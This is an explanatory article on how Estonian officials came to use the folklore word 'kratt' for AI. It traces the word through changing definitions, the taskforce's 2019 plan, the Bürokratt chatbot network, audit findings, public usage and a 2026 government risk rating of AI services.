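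ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* points out that Michal did not explain how the state would assign that responsibility. In most countries the person or company that deploys a software tool is responsible for what it does, and an identity number does not by itself change this. The identity could still serve some of the purposes of the register that the taskforce rejected in 2019. If it showed an agent's spending limit, the roaster could check that limit before roasting ten times the usual amount of coffee.

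## How did "kratt" become Estonia's official word for AI?

Estonia never passed the kratt law, but its officials kept using the word "kratt". In March 2018 they used it for systems that act entirely by themselves. By May 2019 they were using it for software that checks whether a farmer has mown a meadow, and by 2022 it was part of the name of a government chatbot.

### A narrower definition

In its March 2018 announcement, the Government Office of Estonia defined "artificial intelligences, or so-called kratts" as "fully autonomous information systems". The "so-called" suggests that the office expected readers to know the word already, probably from the debate on the kratt law. The definition suited that debate, because responsibility is hardest to settle when no person makes the decision.

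The expert group also had to tell the public about kratts, so it set up a website, kratid.ee, and collected ideas for using them.

By the time Estonia's AI Taskforce reported in May 2019, "kratt" meant a practical application of narrow AI "performing a specific function". The taskforce's typical example was a chatbot that answers customers' simpler questions. The taskforce explained that the word had at first also covered strong AI, which could solve any task much as a person would, but that it was leaving this out for the time being because no such system existed yet. A kratt could be pure software or part of a machine such as a drone or a driverless car.

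That explains only half of the change. The 2018 definition also required a kratt to be fully autonomous, and the taskforce dropped this condition too. Autonomy is separate from breadth of ability. A driverless car does one narrow job without a human, while a system with much broader abilities might still need an official to approve everything it did. None of the 16 kratts that the taskforce found in the public sector was fully autonomous, so under the 2018 definition the public sector would have had none.

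The taskforce suggested raising the number of institutions that used kratts from 10 to 25 by the end of 2020, and having five reusable components ready by then. On 5 June 2019 the e-Estonia council, which manages the development of the digital state, approved the plan. Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI* described a kratt to foreign readers as something like a "gremlin" or a "goblin", and reported that the government expected the number of its kratts to rise from 16 to 50 the next year. In February 2020 there were at least 27, according to a government text reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *What is Kratt?*.

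### Who chose the word, and why?

The taskforce credited the word to "initiators" it did not name. The Government Office, where Kaevats worked, had launched the project with the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, where Sikkut was a deputy secretary general. Both men spoke for the project in the March 2018 announcement. Kaevats was therefore probably one of the initiators and may have helped bring the word into government, but this doesn't show that he thought of it. "Kratt law" was a popular name, and such names often have no traceable author.

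Sikkut's part in the official usage is easier to establish, because he chaired the taskforce that narrowed the definition and signed the foreword that explained the choice.

Sikkut explained the choice of "kratt" by saying that the public wanted the authorities to be careful with AI. The taskforce also had to explain AI to the whole country, and a creature from folk tales may well have made the subject more familiar to people with no technical training.

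In the same foreword, Sikkut hoped to turn kratts into an "Estonian trademark". That aim fits awkwardly with the warning, since a story about a servant that may harm its master should make customers hesitate. Officials could perhaps have both promoted kratts and warned about them, but they went on to use the word mostly for promotion.

### #KrattAI and Bürokratt

The taskforce's report already used the next brand name, #bürokratt, for a proposed virtual assistant for the whole digital state. The name is a pun on "bürokraat", the Estonian for bureaucrat. In English, officials called much the same idea #KrattAI. IRCAI's *KrattAI* (2021), an entry in an international research centre's collection of AI projects, lists the Bürokratt page on kratid.ee as the project's website.

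Under the #KrattAI plan, people would speak to whichever assistant they already used, on any device, and it would reach the right public service for them. A parent might ask a phone to renew a child's passport and then ask about family benefits, without knowing which agency handled either. The assistant would rely on a network of public and private AI applications that could pass requests to one another. In the text that ComplexDiscovery reprints, the government said #KrattAI was not simply a project to build a state assistant, "although this might be necessary as an interim step".

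According to *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System Interfaces*, a University of Tartu master's thesis by Sibata Haag França (2026), officials developed and tested Bürokratt, the interim step, in 2020 and 2021. They launched the first version in 2022 and from 2023 expanded it into a network of chatbots on government agencies' websites.

By May 2025 the state had spent more than €6 million on developing Bürokratt, and ten public institutions were using it, according to the Estonian National Audit Office's review *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (Riigikontroll, 2025). That September, Liutkevičius (2025), an official in charge of AI and innovation, presented a version built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. It answers only from the institution's own data, a limit meant to stop it making things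 up. One institution had it on its website, and more than ten others were testing it.

The network was still being built. Liutkevičius reported good progress on the components that would let the chatbots work together, including a way to anonymise what people type. Sibata Haag França describes a vision for the years after 2026 in which each institution would run its own AI agent within a cooperative network. This is close to the #KrattAI that the government described in 2020.

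### When is a kratt not AI?

The definition had meanwhile changed again to restore autonomy, though without the word "fully". Riigikontroll quotes a version from kratid.ee that describes a kratt as a practical application of AI that is autonomous, can learn, and does what a person would usually do.

Specialists told the auditors that several of the kratts listed on kratid.ee could not learn and were therefore not AI. Riigikontroll likewise classed a program as ordinary automation if it has fixed inputs and outputs and cannot adapt how it works. Such a program may still be useful, since tasks like sending reminder letters on the right day don't require learning.

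The site listed more than 130 kratts from 53 public institutions, with health care the largest group. But nobody had updated the list for two or three years, and some of the kratts were no longer in use. The auditors sent their own questionnaire to 58 institutions. Of the 48 that replied, 20 had built a total of about 30 AI systems, most of which were still in trials.

The two totals are not directly comparable, because the list covers more institutions and includes one-off projects. Still, 130 was a very misleading count of the kratts at work for the state. It is also hard to tell whether Estonia reached its goal of 50 kratts on time, because the economic affairs ministry had never written a progress report on its AI plans.

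### Eesti.ai, tehisaru and other names

Officials called the first national AI plan, for 2019 to 2021, the "kratikava", or kratt plan, and used the word again for the second, *Kratikava 2022–2023*. In English, the OECD's policy catalogue lists the second plan as *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), while Digital Watch lists it as *Estonia’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023*. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications (Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium) issued the third plan with two other ministries. Its title, *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026* ("AI action plan"), doesn't mention the kratt.

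The kratt disappeared from the plan's cover, but according to Riigikontroll the plan still describes what a kratt is. Officials also kept coining words from "kratt". A reusable component that any agency or company can build on is a "kratijupp", or piece of a kratt. Slides on the Estonian Research Council (ETAG) website, *Tehisintellekti ajastu uue toostusrevolutsiooni tulek* (2023), describe the Estonian state as "krativäeline", roughly "kratt-powered".

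"Tehisaru", literally "artificial reason", is a plainer Estonian term for AI than the standard "tehisintellekt". In *Tanel Tammet* (2025), an interview with "tehisaru" in its headline, the computer scientist warns that stupid AI is driving Estonians into a foreign cultural space. The university library that catalogued the interview filed it under "tehisintellekt". Both words refer to the technology as a whole, while "kratt" officially refers to one application of it, so "tehisaru" is mainly an alternative to "tehisintellekt" rather than to "kratt". The IT industry association ITL (2026) uses "tehisintellekt" once in its position paper and "AI" after that.

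The word "kratt" competes more directly with the names of new government programmes, such as Eesti.ai. The business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported in *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026) that Luukas Ilves would lead public-sector AI adoption from October 2026 as part of the Eesti.ai council. "Eesti" is Estonian for Estonia, so people can understand the name without knowing any folklore.

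The Information System Authority (RIA), which develops Bürokratt, has also chosen a different name for its newer project. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* calls it Aruait, or "Reason Reserve". An "ait" is a granary, which a kratt would have filled, so the name still comes from the farmyard. Aruait is meant to develop the rules and technology that would let public bodies use "autonomous AI assistants" securely.

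Reports on the plan to give AI agents digital identities use other terms. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) uses the government's term, "AI ID codes". In November, Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported that the government had approved the codes despite criticism, and that they should show whether a person or their "AI agent" had acted.

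Somewhat oddly, a chatbot that explains how to renew a passport has "kratt" in its name, while an agent that buys things on its owner's behalf does not. The agent is much closer to the kratt of March 2018 and of the legends.

The kratt also didn't become much of a trademark in Estonia's own branding. Brand Estonia's *The use of AI-generated visuals*, part of the official guide to presenting the country, advises designers not to use AI for pictures of real things such as cities and animals. It recommends AI for images that bring mythology to life, including "unicorns, kratts, spirits and more".

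### Did the public take to the word?

Researchers cannot answer this from the survey figures in the taskforce's report, because officials had only begun to promote the word. A proper test would be to ask half of a sample about "kratts" and the other half about "AI", and compare the answers.

In 2023, four years after the government adopted "kratt", the press and the public generally used the terms "tehisintellekt" and "ChatGPT", according to Tins's *Narrating Artificial Intelligence (AI) in 2023*. Tins therefore searched for those terms when he collected stories that Estonians told about AI in newspaper comments, a Facebook group, a technology forum and Telegram chats. He found 22 threads with such stories in May 2023 and 15 in September.

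His search for those two terms would miss a thread in which everyone wrote only "kratt". But Tins is an Estonian folklorist, and he would have had good reason to search for "kratt" too if people had commonly used the word for AI.

One commenter in September did bring up the legend, calling AI "the grain thief, the gold thief, Kratt". The commenter complained that people always forget that if the farmer gave the kratt nothing to steal, it came and "eliminated that farmer". Tins puts this among the sceptical stories that treat AI as diabolical. So the warning about leaving a kratt idle was still being repeated, but this commenter took it from the old tales and used it against the technology the government was promoting.

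The comparison also appears in writing for readers abroad. In Eesti Elu, Merirand uses the legend, including the idle kratt, to explain the national AI plan, and adds that kratts are "held in high regard in Estonia". The auditors' survey suggests less enthusiasm, at least for the state's own kratts. Ten of the institutions surveyed used Bürokratt, the most widely used Estonian system, while 35 were using or had used ChatGPT.

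Critics have focused more on the policy than on the word. Mällo, in *Can AI be the tool to bring e-state closer to its citizens?*, objects that the kratt strategy "primarily aims to replace human public servants with AI machines". This is too harsh on the taskforce, which wrote that kratts support people in their work and do not necessarily replace them. But Mällo's reading has some basis. Estonia's population is shrinking and ageing, so the taskforce also wanted to automate as many tasks as possible.

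Mällo would rather give every citizen a personal AI assistant that could negotiate with the AI systems of companies and the state. This would be closer to the folklore, in which a farmer's kratt worked for the farmer. The state's kratts work for the agencies that run them.

Sibata Haag França reaches a related conclusion about Bürokratt after analysing strategies, official web pages, news articles and other public texts. These mostly describe citizens as users who will get better services, and seldom as people who could challenge the system or influence how it is run. The analysis shows how institutions and the press present Bürokratt, but not what its users think.

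### A yellow mark for Bürokratt

The official warning about unattended kratts seems to have faded quickly. A year after Sikkut's foreword, the *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, found that discussion of AI in Estonia was still mostly about its benefits. RIA also describes Bürokratt in friendly terms, as a service that understands everyday Estonian, is available around the clock, and passes people to a customer service representative if it gets stuck.

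The narrower definition may be part of the reason. It let the word cover systems that only help officials, as all the kratts in public use did in 2019, and such systems give their masters little to fear. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours wastes somebody's morning, and a wrong answer about a benefit deadline could do more harm, but neither is as serious as a kratt burning down its master's house.

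According to Riigikontroll, the quality of Bürokratt's answers depends largely on how much effort each institution puts into training it. An agency that installs Bürokratt and then neglects it will probably get poor answers, a mild version of what Sikkut warned about.

In November 2026 the government did issue a warning that covered Bürokratt, but on different grounds. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, in charge of AI policy since January 2025, published assessments of 14 AI and cloud services. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia Warns Families About DeepSeek* that on 23 November the minister, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, urged households and businesses to avoid three of them: DeepSeek, Qwen and Botastico.

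The ministry used traffic-light colours, as nra.lv's *Tieslietu ministrija Igaunijā rekomendē izdzēst šīs trīs aplikācijas no telefona* (2026) explains. Green means that a service is safe, and red means that the risk is very high and people should not use it. Bürokratt got yellow, like ChatGPT and Claude, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026).

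A yellow rating means that people should check what they are about to enter, because the service might, for example, send the data outside the European Union. Someone who asks a yellow-rated chatbot about sick pay would be wise to leave out the diagnosis. The rating is unrelated to whether the software is idle or disobedient.
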